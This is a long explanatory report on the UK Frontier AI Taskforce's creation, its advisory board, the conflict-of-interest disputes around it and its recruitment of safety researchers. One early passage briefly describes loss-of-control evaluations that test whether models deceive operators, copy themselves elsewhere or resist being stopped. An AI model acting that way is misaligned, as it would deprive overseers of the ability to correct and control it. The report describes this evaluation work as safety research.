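# The UK Frontier AI Taskforce as a Route from AI Safety Research into Government

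## What the Taskforce was and why it was set up

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a small unit of the UK government that spent the second half of 2023 building a team of researchers to test the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry in charge of AI policy, and started with £100 million. The government announced it in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce and renamed it on 7 September. On 2 November, the last day of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, it became a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The Taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, had been appointed less than twenty weeks earlier.

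The institute has continued since the government that created it left office. In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute, a name DSIT linked to its work on national security threats. In its annual report for 2025 to 2026, DSIT said the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models.

### Frontier models, evaluations and alignment

"Frontier AI" is the government's term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The standard moves with the technology, so a frontier model of 2023 would be far from the frontier now. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the Taskforce's successor, acknowledges that people dispute the term. It also includes narrow systems, which perform one specific task, where the potential for harm is high. "Foundation model", the phrase in the Taskforce's first name, describes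 how a system is made. A foundation model learns from huge volumes of text, images or other data and can then perform many different tasks, as the models behind ChatGPT do. Many foundation models are too weak to need a national unit's attention.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might check whether a model gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack, or whether clever wording can get it to help after it has refused. An evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it has none, because testers may not have looked hard enough. DSIT accepted this from the start and said that AISI would not declare any system "safe".

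Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, while evaluation measures how those systems behave. The two overlap in evaluations that look for signs of loss of control, the risk that people can no longer effectively constrain what an AI system does. These evaluations test whether a model can deceive the people operating it, copy itself to other computers or adapt to attempts to stop it. In 2023 the people who had thought longest about those behaviours were mostly alignment researchers, and few of them worked for governments.

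### Why a government would want its own testers

The problem, according to DSIT, was that only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, most of that work was done inside the large AI companies, and no government or other outsider could verify the results. A minister who wanted to know whether a new model could help somebody make a weapon had to ask the company selling it, and even an honest answer might be based on an easy test. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, added that companies have incentives to build the best models fastest, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework".

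Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, slightly overstated the case when he said in that speech that only AI's developers were testing its safety. ARC Evals, an American non-profit, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their systems before release, as the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) itself noted in its first progress report that September. So outside testing was possible without a government laboratory, but a non-profit could not easily supply secret knowledge. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, the technology secretary Michelle Donelan (2023) argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge and could create legal trouble for private actors. She also argued, correctly, that governments will not regulate AI well until they understand it better. But a ministry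 could learn a lot by hiring consultants, so only the national security argument really calls for testers inside the state.

DSIT was not equipped to do any of this in the spring of 2023. When Hogarth arrived in June, the department employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join in April and had three years' experience in the field.

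### From national capability to safety, March to November 2023

The Taskforce was originally meant to build up the UK's AI capability. The UK government first mentioned it publicly in March 2023, in the Integrated Review Refresh, a statement of foreign and security policy. The government promised a joint task force with industry to "advance UK sovereign capability in foundation models", meaning the capacity to develop and use such systems without relying on other countries. The task force's early priority would be a plan for advancing the UK's AI capability, and the passage did not mention testing models for danger.

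The UK government announced an initial £100 million for the Taskforce on 24 April, in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. Sunak and Donelan said that the Taskforce would invest the money in foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement, with the first pilots in public services expected within six months. Safety was already part of the plan, and Donelan called the safety and reliability of these systems the greatest capability the country could develop. But the argument for safety was that businesses and the public would use AI more if they trusted it.

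On 24 May Sunak met the heads of the three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in Downing Street. According to the joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats", and the executives agreed to work closely with the Taskforce. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) that Sunak surprised the visitors by turning from economic opportunity to risk, and asked why they had signed a declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

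The second detail is hard to reconcile with the dates. *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the government's 7 June announcement of its AI safety summit, dated the experts' warning to the previous week, after the meeting. Perhaps someone remembered two conversations as one. The joint statement still shows that extreme risks were under discussion in May.

In April the £100 million was for infrastructure and procurement. Seven weeks later, on 12 June, Sunak (2023) said in *PM London Tech Week speech* that with this sum the UK was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". He also announced that the three companies had promised the government early or priority access to their models. Hogarth described the money in the same way in a public call for recruits, quoted in the online forum post *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*: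 "We have £100m to spend on AI safety". Neither the April announcement nor the June speech divided the money between safety research and the Taskforce's other work, so Sunak's comparison counts the whole budget as safety spending. The comparison may still have been true, since hardly any other government was spending much on AI safety.

Hogarth was appointed on 18 June. The Taskforce adopted its new name with its first progress report on 7 September. Ministers told both Houses on 19 September that "Frontier" acknowledged the Taskforce's role in evaluating risk from systems that could threaten public safety and global security (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023). Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 26 October. The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and the Taskforce became AISI on the second day.

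### The chair

Hogarth came from technology and investment and had no civil service career. He had co-founded Songkick, a concert discovery service that Warner Music acquired in 2017, according to the Reuters report *Tech entrepreneur Hogarth to head UK's AI taskforce* (The Financial Express, 2023). He had also founded the venture capital fund Plural, held a visiting professorship at University College London and, since 2018, co-written the *State of AI Report*, an annual survey of the field. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* emphasised his commercial experience and connections, and mentioned in its notes that he had agreed to measures on conflicts of interest, including selling some holdings.

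He was an unusual choice because of an essay he had published in the *Financial Times* that April, about two months before his appointment. In it, he used the phrase "God-like AI" for a superhuman intelligence that could be "a force beyond our control or understanding" (quoted in Longreads, *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI*, 2023). He urged companies to put more into alignment research and to collaborate instead of racing. He was himself a small shareholder in Anthropic, and wrote that he could no longer invest in companies that made the race worse.

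An extract from Hogarth's *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023) calls on governments to hold hearings and question the heads of AI companies under oath about when they expected to build God-like AI. Hogarth also wanted governments to demand a complete record of the security problems found in testing and evidence that the companies understood how their models worked, and to have independent experts cross-examine the companies. He supported significant regulation and a plan to turn the leading companies into something like Cern, the European physics laboratory that many states run together. He doubted that much of this would happen before a catastrophe prompted governments to act.

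The Taskforce he then joined would go further than that programme by running its own tests, instead of only questioning executives about theirs. But unlike that programme, it had no legal power to put anyone under oath or to make a company hand over a model or a document.

### A start-up under ordinary rules

The Frontier AI Taskforce called itself "a start-up inside government". It was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit behind the UK's Covid-19 vaccine programme, and the government promised Hogarth's team the same agility and delegated authority. According to Tech Monitor, the earlier unit had been able to make decisions, investments and policy suggestions faster than government otherwise could. The comparison is limited because vaccine makers want to sell vaccines, so a unit with money and permission to move quickly can get what it needs. The Frontier AI Taskforce could pay researchers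 and contractors, but a developer that preferred to keep its model to itself had no particular reason to sell access to it.

The Taskforce was functionally part of DSIT, not a separate organisation in law or accounting. The department's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, was the accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for how public money is spent. Ministers were accountable to Parliament for the Taskforce as they were for the rest of the department. The Taskforce's spending went into DSIT's ordinary accounts and was subject to the usual Treasury controls. A senior responsible officer in DSIT oversaw the civil servants who worked alongside the researchers. The permanent secretary confirmed to the Lords committee examining large language models that the department's normal conflict-of-interest procedures also applied (Munby, 2023).

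The Taskforce had no exemption from the rules that slow down other parts of government. The June announcement of Hogarth's appointment promised delegated authority but did not specify which decisions or how much money this covered, and the September progress report did not mention it. The Taskforce's access to the prime minister set it apart. Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the secretary of state at DSIT, and the Taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had come from running the prime minister's domestic private office. A unit that can take problems to Downing Street needs few formal exemptions, but it depends on the prime minister staying interested.

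### The parts that stayed behind

Even after the renaming, testing was only part of the Taskforce's work. The September statement to Parliament listed three jobs: developing safety research, strengthening the UK's AI capability, and delivering uses of frontier models in the public sector. In November the government moved safety research and evaluation to AISI, while the search for public-sector uses and the work on national capability stayed in DSIT as policy functions (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). Members of Parliament later suggested to Donelan that the focus had moved "much more exclusively to safety". She disagreed, arguing that dealing with the risks was how the country would be able to seize the opportunities (UK Parliament transcript). That may have described government policy as a whole, but it does not describe the institute well, because the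 institute had dropped two of the Taskforce's three jobs.

The Taskforce's research team became the initial core of AISI. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* confirmed that Hogarth would remain chair and that the Taskforce's advisory board would now advise the institute. The government also promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024 to 2025 level of funding each year for the rest of the decade, if the institute could show it still needed the money.

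Sunak announced the summit on 7 June and the companies' promise of access on 12 June, both before Hogarth had the job. By then the government had also begun to call the £100 million safety money. These dates make it less obvious that all this was the work of the researchers and advisers who came in with Hogarth. They leave open what the summit would have lacked without the people who arrived over the following months, and how much of AISI's mandate to test frontier models ministers and the companies had already settled before those people could shape it.

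## The advisory board: who sat on it and what interests they held

Hogarth announced the first seven members of the Frontier AI Taskforce's expert advisory board on 7 September 2023, eight weeks before the summit. They were three national security officials, two AI researchers, a doctor and an investor.

Yoshua Bengio brought scientific standing. He is a professor at the Université de Montréal, founded the research institute Mila, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. Paul Christiano had spent his career on alignment, running OpenAI's language model alignment team before co-founding the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit.

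The security officials outnumbered the researchers. Anne Keast-Butler was the director of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and Matt Collins was the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security. Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security, had been a technology entrepreneur and venture capitalist. As government officials, all three could connect the Taskforce to the secret knowledge that Donelan argued only governments could bring to such tests.

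Helen Stokes-Lampard was a practising GP and chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Matt Clifford, the vice-chair, had co-founded Entrepreneur First, an investment firm that helps people start technology companies. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, and was the prime minister's joint representative for the summit. Including Hogarth, three of the eight people at the top of the Taskforce had been venture investors.

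Five days after the announcement, Hogarth had to defend his choices to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Baroness Harding said he seemed to be building a "single-discipline task force". Hogarth replied that AI companies had been left to work out the security implications of their own software, with no connection to the people inside governments who understood those threats, and that he wanted to connect the two groups. His example of a security failure that ordinary people had felt was WannaCry, the ransomware attack that disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts and did £90 million of damage. He had chosen Stokes-Lampard because she could describe what happens when patients arrive having diagnosed themselves with ChatGPT.

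The membership fits that explanation well. Someone who only wanted a board to endorse alignment researchers' worries would not have needed the head of GCHQ. But Harding had a point, since one GP had to cover nearly all of AI's other possible effects on society. The board had no lawyer, economist or specialist in discrimination.

### What the board could do, and who joined later

The board could advise, but Hogarth, DSIT and ministers made the decisions. The Taskforce published the members' names without terms of reference, and no minutes of their meetings seem to be public. In AISI's *Our fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth thanked the members for their support over the year but did not describe any advice they had given. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the board met or whether it changed any decisions.

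Serving on the advisory board probably did not take much of anyone's time. Hogarth did his own unpaid role alongside his day job, and Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* lists his 2025 term as chair at 10 days a year. The directors of intelligence agencies are unlikely to have given more. They may have been useful to the Taskforce mainly because its staff could phone them.

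While this board was forming, the government closed two older sources of advice, the AI Council and the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, explained the closures to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 28 November (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said the members' terms had ended and that a body meeting every quarter kept the department constantly preparing for the next meeting or responding to the last one. He preferred a pool of experts whom officials could consult when needed. When the Bishop of Leeds asked whether AISI employed any ethicists, Camrose did not know. An official, Sam Cannicott, named Rumman Chowdhury, who had sat on the data ethics board and was "now part of the safety institute board".

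The government seems to have identified only one later member, Chowdhury, and even her position is unclear. In October, the Frontier AI Taskforce had announced her as a recruit from the organisation Humane Intelligence with expertise in evaluating social harms, which sounds more like a staff or consulting job than a board seat. If Cannicott was right about the board, she filled part of the gap that Harding had noticed. Clifford appears to have stayed on. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) still listed him as vice-chair of AISI's board in January 2026. The entry may be out of date, because it also listed him as the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities, a post that The Stack reports he gave up in 2025.

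### Whether the advisers were forecasters

None of the Taskforce's seven advisers forecast AI for a living, though people sometimes describe them as coming from forecasting research, which estimates when AI capabilities will arrive and how likely various outcomes are. Christiano comes closest because he has stated odds in public, but the press has not always reported them carefully. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* attributed to him a "50/50" chance of AI wiping out humanity. According to a social media post reproduced in the same article, he put the chance of doom at 50% once AI systems are as intelligent as humans.

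If someone thinks human-level AI has a 60% chance of arriving in the next few decades, and that there is no such danger without it, then a 50% chance of doom conditional on its arrival means a 30% chance overall for that period. "Doom" is also a looser word than "extinction". Either way, the figure is a researcher's opinion about his own field, and working in a field is different from measuring its risks statistically.

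Hogarth, an investor who chaired the Taskforce rather than advising it, also made predictions by extrapolation. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the computing power used for a single model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade and might grow by a factor of up to a million in the next. He also told the committee that about ten models on the scale of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would exist by the middle of 2024.

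Lizzie Greenhalgh, DSIT's deputy director for AI regulation, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the department had "AI forecasters" in its central AI risk function, which scanned for risks across the whole economy and was separate from AISI. She did not name them. There is no good evidence that forecasting researchers advised the Taskforce, and the claim that they did may have come from confusing the two teams.

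### Advisers with more than one role

Several of the advisers had other ties to the Taskforce's work. Christiano had co-founded ARC, which housed ARC Evals, and the Taskforce named ARC Evals as a partner in the same report that announced his seat on the board. Clifford helped run the summit while serving as vice-chair of the body preparing material for it. The Taskforce presented this as a strength, showing how well the government was coordinating its work on frontier AI.

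The UK later commissioned Bengio for a second role, as chair of the *International AI Safety Report*. This survey of the scientific evidence was announced at the summit and appeared in an interim version in May 2024 and in full in January 2025. The project involved representatives of 30 countries, and AISI provided its secretariat, so Bengio was advising the institute while its staff supported his report.

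There were two months to prepare a summit, so it made good sense to use people who already knew one another. Clifford could take a question from the researchers to the diplomats without arranging a meeting. Christiano's position was more awkward, because an adviser who thinks well of the organisation he founded may be sincere and still be the wrong person to ask about it. The Taskforce published no rule about when he should recuse himself.

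### The charge

In October 2023, The Citizens, a non-profit that investigates technology and democracy, criticised these connections in a dossier that described the Taskforce as "riddled with conflicts of interest". Byline Times published the findings in an article, *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. It also directed readers to a Politico story about the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's AI agenda.

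Much of the case concerned effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Its donors had become major funders of research into AI catastrophe, mainly through Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded by the Facebook billionaire Dustin Moskovitz. The movement's reputation was very low at the time because Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its most prominent donors, was facing fraud charges over the collapse of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX.

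The Citizens wrote most about Christiano. When Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, he worked for OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and lived with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising ARC, which had received a good deal of money from funders connected to the movement. Christiano also sat on the board of Ought, which took $5 million from an FTX fund in 2022. DSIT did not respond when Byline Times asked whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

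The other complaints were about ties to companies. Google had given Mila about $10 million in three grants since 2016. Bengio had co-founded Element AI, which was sold to ServiceNow, a software company that supplied the UK government. He remained a research adviser to ServiceNow. DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Clifford's Entrepreneur First.

Nobody identified a decision that an adviser had distorted for money, but the charge doesn't depend on one. Suppose a single philanthropic network funds most of the research into AI catastrophe. A government looking for experts on the subject will then find people whom the network supports. They'll recommend organisations they trust, which the network also supports, and to ministers this will sound like agreement between independent experts. All of them could be honest, and the harms that the network finds less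 urgent, such as biased algorithms, disinformation and the market power of a few companies, would still get less attention. According to The Citizens, this suits the large AI companies, which would rather discuss a distant apocalypse than their present conduct, and which may also gain if worries about safety keep smaller rivals out.

That argument about how ideas reach governments is serious and does not depend on the dossier's weaker items. Google's grants went to a large institute, not to Bengio personally. Hassabis had invested in Clifford's firm, which might make Clifford grateful but would not make him richer if DeepMind prospered. The Citizens discussed only three of the seven board members, leaving out Stokes-Lampard and the three security officials. It also discussed David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher working with the Taskforce.

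The part about the companies is the least convincing. Hogarth seems unlikely to have been protecting the AI companies from scrutiny, since he had written that April that governments should question the companies' chief executives under oath.

### The replies

The government said that DSIT's ordinary conflict-of-interest rules also covered the advisers, along with the standard rules on business appointments when they left. Byline Times asked what this meant in practice and got no reply, so outsiders could not tell whether the rules were working.

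The security officials on the board did not depend on Open Philanthropy or an AI company for their income, and they could check alarming claims about cyberattacks or biological weapons against information the state already held. They were less able to check claims that future models might escape human control, which is where the network's influence would matter most. The board depended on Bengio and Christiano to assess those claims, neither of whom was known as a sceptic.

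The taskforce also faced a shortage of people. Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that private employers were offering the researchers he wanted ten times what the government could. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, said at the same hearing that most of the leading work took place in industrial laboratories. Baroness Stowell, the committee's chair, accepted that anyone brought in from industry would inevitably have conflicts of interest and that these had to be managed.

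Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who also gave evidence that afternoon, was wary of the whole idea of artificial intelligence and much more interested in who controls the technology. He had also worked for Amazon, and his chair at Cambridge is called the DeepMind Professorship of Machine Learning. Even the critics had company ties, so a rule against such ties would have left the board without expertise. But Lawrence's appearance also shows that experts with a different outlook existed and were willing to talk to the government. A lack of candidates without company ties therefore can't explain why neither of the board's AI researchers came from that side of the argument.

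### What the declarations revealed

Hogarth had the most obvious financial conflict because he held shares in companies that his unit might test. At the September hearing, Stowell urged him to let DSIT publish the arrangements for managing the conflict, for his own protection. He welcomed the idea but wanted to wait until the share sales were complete. Ten days later, she wrote to the department's permanent secretary, Sarah Munby. Munby replied on 19 October that she had reviewed his direct and indirect holdings in detail and was putting measures in place for each. She would not release the statement that she and Hogarth had signed, because it was commercially sensitive.

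The details became public when DSIT first published *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024) on 18 October 2024, sixteen months after Hogarth took the job. According to the updated version, four of his investments fell directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Stability AI and two smaller firms, Conjecture and Lakera. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and in Faculty, a British AI company that DSIT considered out of scope. He arranged to receive no personal gain from his Stability AI shares.

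DSIT fixed the sale price of Hogarth's shares at the level of June 2023, when he became chair, so he gave up any later rise in their value. He called the exercise "reasonably expensive", and joked to the peers that there was some lunacy in taking an unpaid job and then selling valuable investments to do it. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share what he learned as chair with his outside businesses. He kept his job at Plural, his venture capital firm, but had to withdraw from its decisions about companies within the institute's scope.

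Hogarth's critics therefore got nearly everything they could have asked for on his financial interests, but they weren't told for more than a year, by which time the summit was long over and AISI was testing models. Meanwhile, the House of Lords committee had called in its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), for stronger governance and transparency in both DSIT and AISI to protect against regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the officials meant to oversee it. After the government responded that May, Stowell complained that it had still done too little about the danger, Computer Weekly reported.

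Clifford's interests became public through a freedom of information request about two Faculty shareholders with posts in DSIT or its agencies. In its *Response* (2024), DSIT said it had published his declaration that same day, 10 October. It released a redacted copy of his appointment letter but withheld the value of his shareholdings. Asked how many potential conflicts it had identified for his review of AI policy that year, DSIT said it did not hold a total.

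The current version of DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* lists about 40 direct investments. None is in OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Several are in AI or computing businesses, including the defence company Helsing, and Clifford has sold his stake in Faculty. He also had shares in Phasecraft, which Hogarth chairs, so the chair and vice-chair had a business connection. A member of Clifford's family was a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit, and had been seconded to DSIT.

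These papers contain little about the Taskforce itself. DSIT dates Clifford's membership of the board from 3 November 2023, the day after the summit, although Hogarth had announced him as vice-chair in September. The detailed restrictions apply to Clifford's later job as the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities, from January 2025. The register may also have been incomplete. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI investment* reported that it left out some of his AI interests, while DSIT insisted that he had declared everything relevant to the department. No comparable register seems to exist for Christiano or Bengio, who were the subject of much of the original complaint.

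### Later careers

Christiano moved to the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, and the argument about his beliefs continued. The Daily Beast reported that staff at the institute's parent agency had revolted against the plan to fast-track him into the job, and it presented his appointment as part of a takeover of US policy by effective altruists. The complaint was about ideology, and people who worry about a revolving door do not usually fear a move from a non-profit into public service.

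In September 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which then vetted former ministers' jobs, approved Sunak's paid, part-time post as a senior adviser to Anthropic, one of the three companies that had promised the Taskforce access to their models. In *Business appointment application* (2025), the committee noted that he had met the company once in office, at the Downing Street meeting of May 2023, and had taken no decisions specific to it. It concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward, but acknowledged that his policies might have benefited a company like Anthropic and that people might think the company was buying access to the government.

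The committee therefore barred Sunak from lobbying the UK government or initiating contact with it on Anthropic's behalf for two years after he left office in July 2024. It also limited him to advice on strategy, economics and geopolitics. Sunak said he would give his pay to a charity he had founded with his wife.

That September Clifford also joined Anthropic, to lead its work with governments outside North America. He first planned to remain chair of ARIA. Anthropic said he would withdraw from any matter involving the company, under an arrangement agreed with ARIA and the business ministry, according to Figueiredo's *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* (2026). Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).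 The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported that ARIA was also an Anthropic customer, although Anthropic said Clifford had no part in the commercial discussions.

Matt Clifford resigned from ARIA on 7 September, saying he did not want his new role at Anthropic to become a distraction (*Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, Times Higher Education, 2026). In openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, the campaigner Tom Darling objected that Clifford would stay for six months as interim chair, with access to confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Darling wanted a legally required cooling-off period for anyone moving from policymaking into the companies their policies affect.

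Nothing in the public record suggests that Sunak or Clifford expected to work for Anthropic when they were preparing the summit, and the company hired them two and three years after it. But the jobs do reveal an odd gap in the precautions. Hogarth had to sell his Anthropic shares to chair the Taskforce, yet his vice-chair, Clifford, could later take a senior job at the same company, at first with the ministry's agreement. On the day Clifford resigned, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) asked whether ministers would review the rules on such moves. Neither that letter nor Onwurah's mentioned his seat on the advisory board of AISI, the body that tests Anthropic's models.

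## Bringing AI safety researchers into the civil service

Testing models takes researchers employed to do it, because an advisory board can't. In June 2023 DSIT had only one such researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, whom Donelan had recruited. Rajkumar and Hogarth started hiring in July. In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) recalled a potential recruit telling them they might find some good people but would perhaps never get anyone like Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Seven months later, Hogarth announced that Irving was joining.

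In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government.

### How a researcher got in

Recruitment often seems to have started with a personal approach. On a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area that autumn, Hogarth learned that AI researchers he hadn't known about were urging their contacts to join. Others had used up some of their goodwill with company leaders to promote the Taskforce's work. In a field this small, asking around is a quick way to find good people, but it also tends to find people who already know one another, a complaint The Citizens made about the advisers.

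A researcher without contacts could fill in an online expression-of-interest form, which didn't require applying for a particular job. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* described two posts that the Taskforce was also advertising on LinkedIn by the end of October. The senior research engineer needed excellent knowledge of how to train, adapt or evaluate the latest models, and the Taskforce wanted people who cared about the long-term implications of their work. The senior software engineer would build tools for the team when ready-made ones weren't good enough.

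Some recruits could keep their other jobs. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford, where he headed a machine learning group. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge who worked on deep learning and alignment, helped to plan the research programme before the summit. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang came on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project, the non-profit they had founded, to develop tests of AI's social effects. These arrangements made it easier for senior people to join a unit that might not exist in a year, and also easier for them to leave it.

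The appointments also had to be legal. The civil service normally has to hire through fair and open competition, but the law allows its regulator, the Civil Service Commission, to make exceptions. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that AISI came to the regulator in 2024 with an unusual problem. The candidates AISI wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying.

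The Commission responded with a "class approval", which let AISI appoint a small number of people directly without asking for permission each time, provided that the jobs and the selection process met agreed conditions. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the results, let AISI make more appointments this way, and later offered the same arrangement to other organisations. The Taskforce's first recruits had arrived before any of this, and its progress reports didn't explain which legal route it had used for them.

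Foreign researchers can get a job at the AI Security Institute (AISI) fairly easily but may have to wait for access to classified information. According to AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Some roles require no vetting. For those that do, the ordinary levels of clearance usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten.

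The best argument for having testers inside government was that they could use secret information, but a researcher who has just arrived from California usually lacks the clearance to do so. AISI therefore needs its AI experts to work with people who already have clearance, and some of its staff come from the intelligence agencies.

### Pay and mission

The Frontier AI Taskforce wrote, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission". It told potential recruits that they would join the first team inside any G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models. The Taskforce also had to compete with the prestige of the leading companies and the chance to learn there from the best people in the field.

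The published salaries come from adverts AISI posted after 2023. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, an AISI job advert, lists total pay of £65,000 to £145,000, made up of a base salary and a "technical talent allowance". At the top level, the allowance is £76,230, more than the base salary of £68,770. The job is outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital and data specialists.

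Staff can spend the allowance as they like, but it doesn't count towards their pensions. AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary, or about £19,900 a year at the top level. If the whole £145,000 in salary and allowance counted, the contribution would be about £42,000.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) will pay more for its most senior scientists. In its 2025 advert *Research Director*, it was willing to consider paying more than £145,000 and asked for a commitment of at least 12 months. It does not offer such pay to non-technical staff. In 2026, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* offered £44,620 for work on the allowances of colleagues, some of whom earned more than three times as much. The advert called pay and retention top priorities for the institute's director and chief technology officer, so the problem Hogarth described in 2023 had not gone away.

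Some recruits take a very large pay cut even at £145,000. Many of AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and some called their time in government a "tour of duty". Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who had chosen the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, led its red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses in their safeguards.

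Jade Leung also took a big pay cut when she left OpenAI for the Taskforce in October 2023. She told Perrigo in *Jade Leung*, a 2024 TIME profile, that a public body should decide how to govern AI, rather than the companies developing it.

Irving expected to give up technical safety research, as well as money, to advise on policy. He explained in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that most of the research he cared about had seemed to need a company's models and computers. He later called this view "a bad take", having decided that AI companies had settled on a fairly narrow set of approaches to safety and that there was much more for independent researchers to do than he had realised. If many people in the laboratories shared his original view, the Taskforce could have made them a better offer by promising good research as well as a good cause.

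Relying on a sense of mission to recruit also affects who applies. People who think advanced AI might be catastrophic have far more reason to accept a fraction of the market salary than people who think the danger is exaggerated. A government team recruited this way will therefore contain few sceptics, even if the hiring is fair. The shortage of sceptics matters more when the team decides which dangers to measure than when it tests whether a model can hack a network, because the result of such a test is hard to dispute.

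### Where the first recruits came from

By 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce had hired researchers who had worked at Microsoft or DeepMind, companies with large AI laboratories. The team also included people from two non-profits, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Redwood, which is American, works on alignment and on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control, while the Center for AI Safety had organised the declaration ranking the risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Taskforce also drew staff from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley.

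Three of the five organisations where the researchers had worked existed mainly to study AI safety, and two of those, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, were also on the Taskforce's first list of partner organisations. The Taskforce didn't name the researchers or say how many there were. "Experience from" DeepMind might mean five years there or one summer.

Leung's background was in governance, the study of how governments and companies should manage AI. At OpenAI she had led work on frontier regulation, international governance and safety procedures for future models. Before joining OpenAI in 2021, she had run research and partnerships at the Centre for the Governance of AI for nearly three years, according to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to Prime Minister* (2025). She was therefore one of the centre's senior staff from about 2018, though this doesn't establish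 that she founded it.

GovAI has continued to supply people to AISI. It runs fellowships for people who want to work on AI policy, and 74 people took part in its three-month programme in 2025. It listed AISI, Google DeepMind and the US Senate among the places its alumni went that year. The connections The Citizens criticised in 2023 have thus become a more or less regular career path. This doesn't prove favouritism, because few places train people for such work.

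### The civil servants

The researchers joined a team of civil servants under Ollie Ilott, the Taskforce's director. Before his time in the prime minister's office, Ilott had run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team and led teams working on Brexit negotiations and legislation. Hogarth considered building the civil service team as important as building the technical one. He praised Ilott's "General Groves" energy, a reference to the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project.

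He was probably right. In about five months, the Taskforce had to put researchers on the payroll, arrange work with 11 outside organisations, find computers to run experiments on and prepare for an international summit. Few people from a machine learning laboratory would have known whom to ask. The Taskforce turned to Downing Street's data science unit for computing, and this solution was easier to find because the Taskforce's director had just come from Downing Street.

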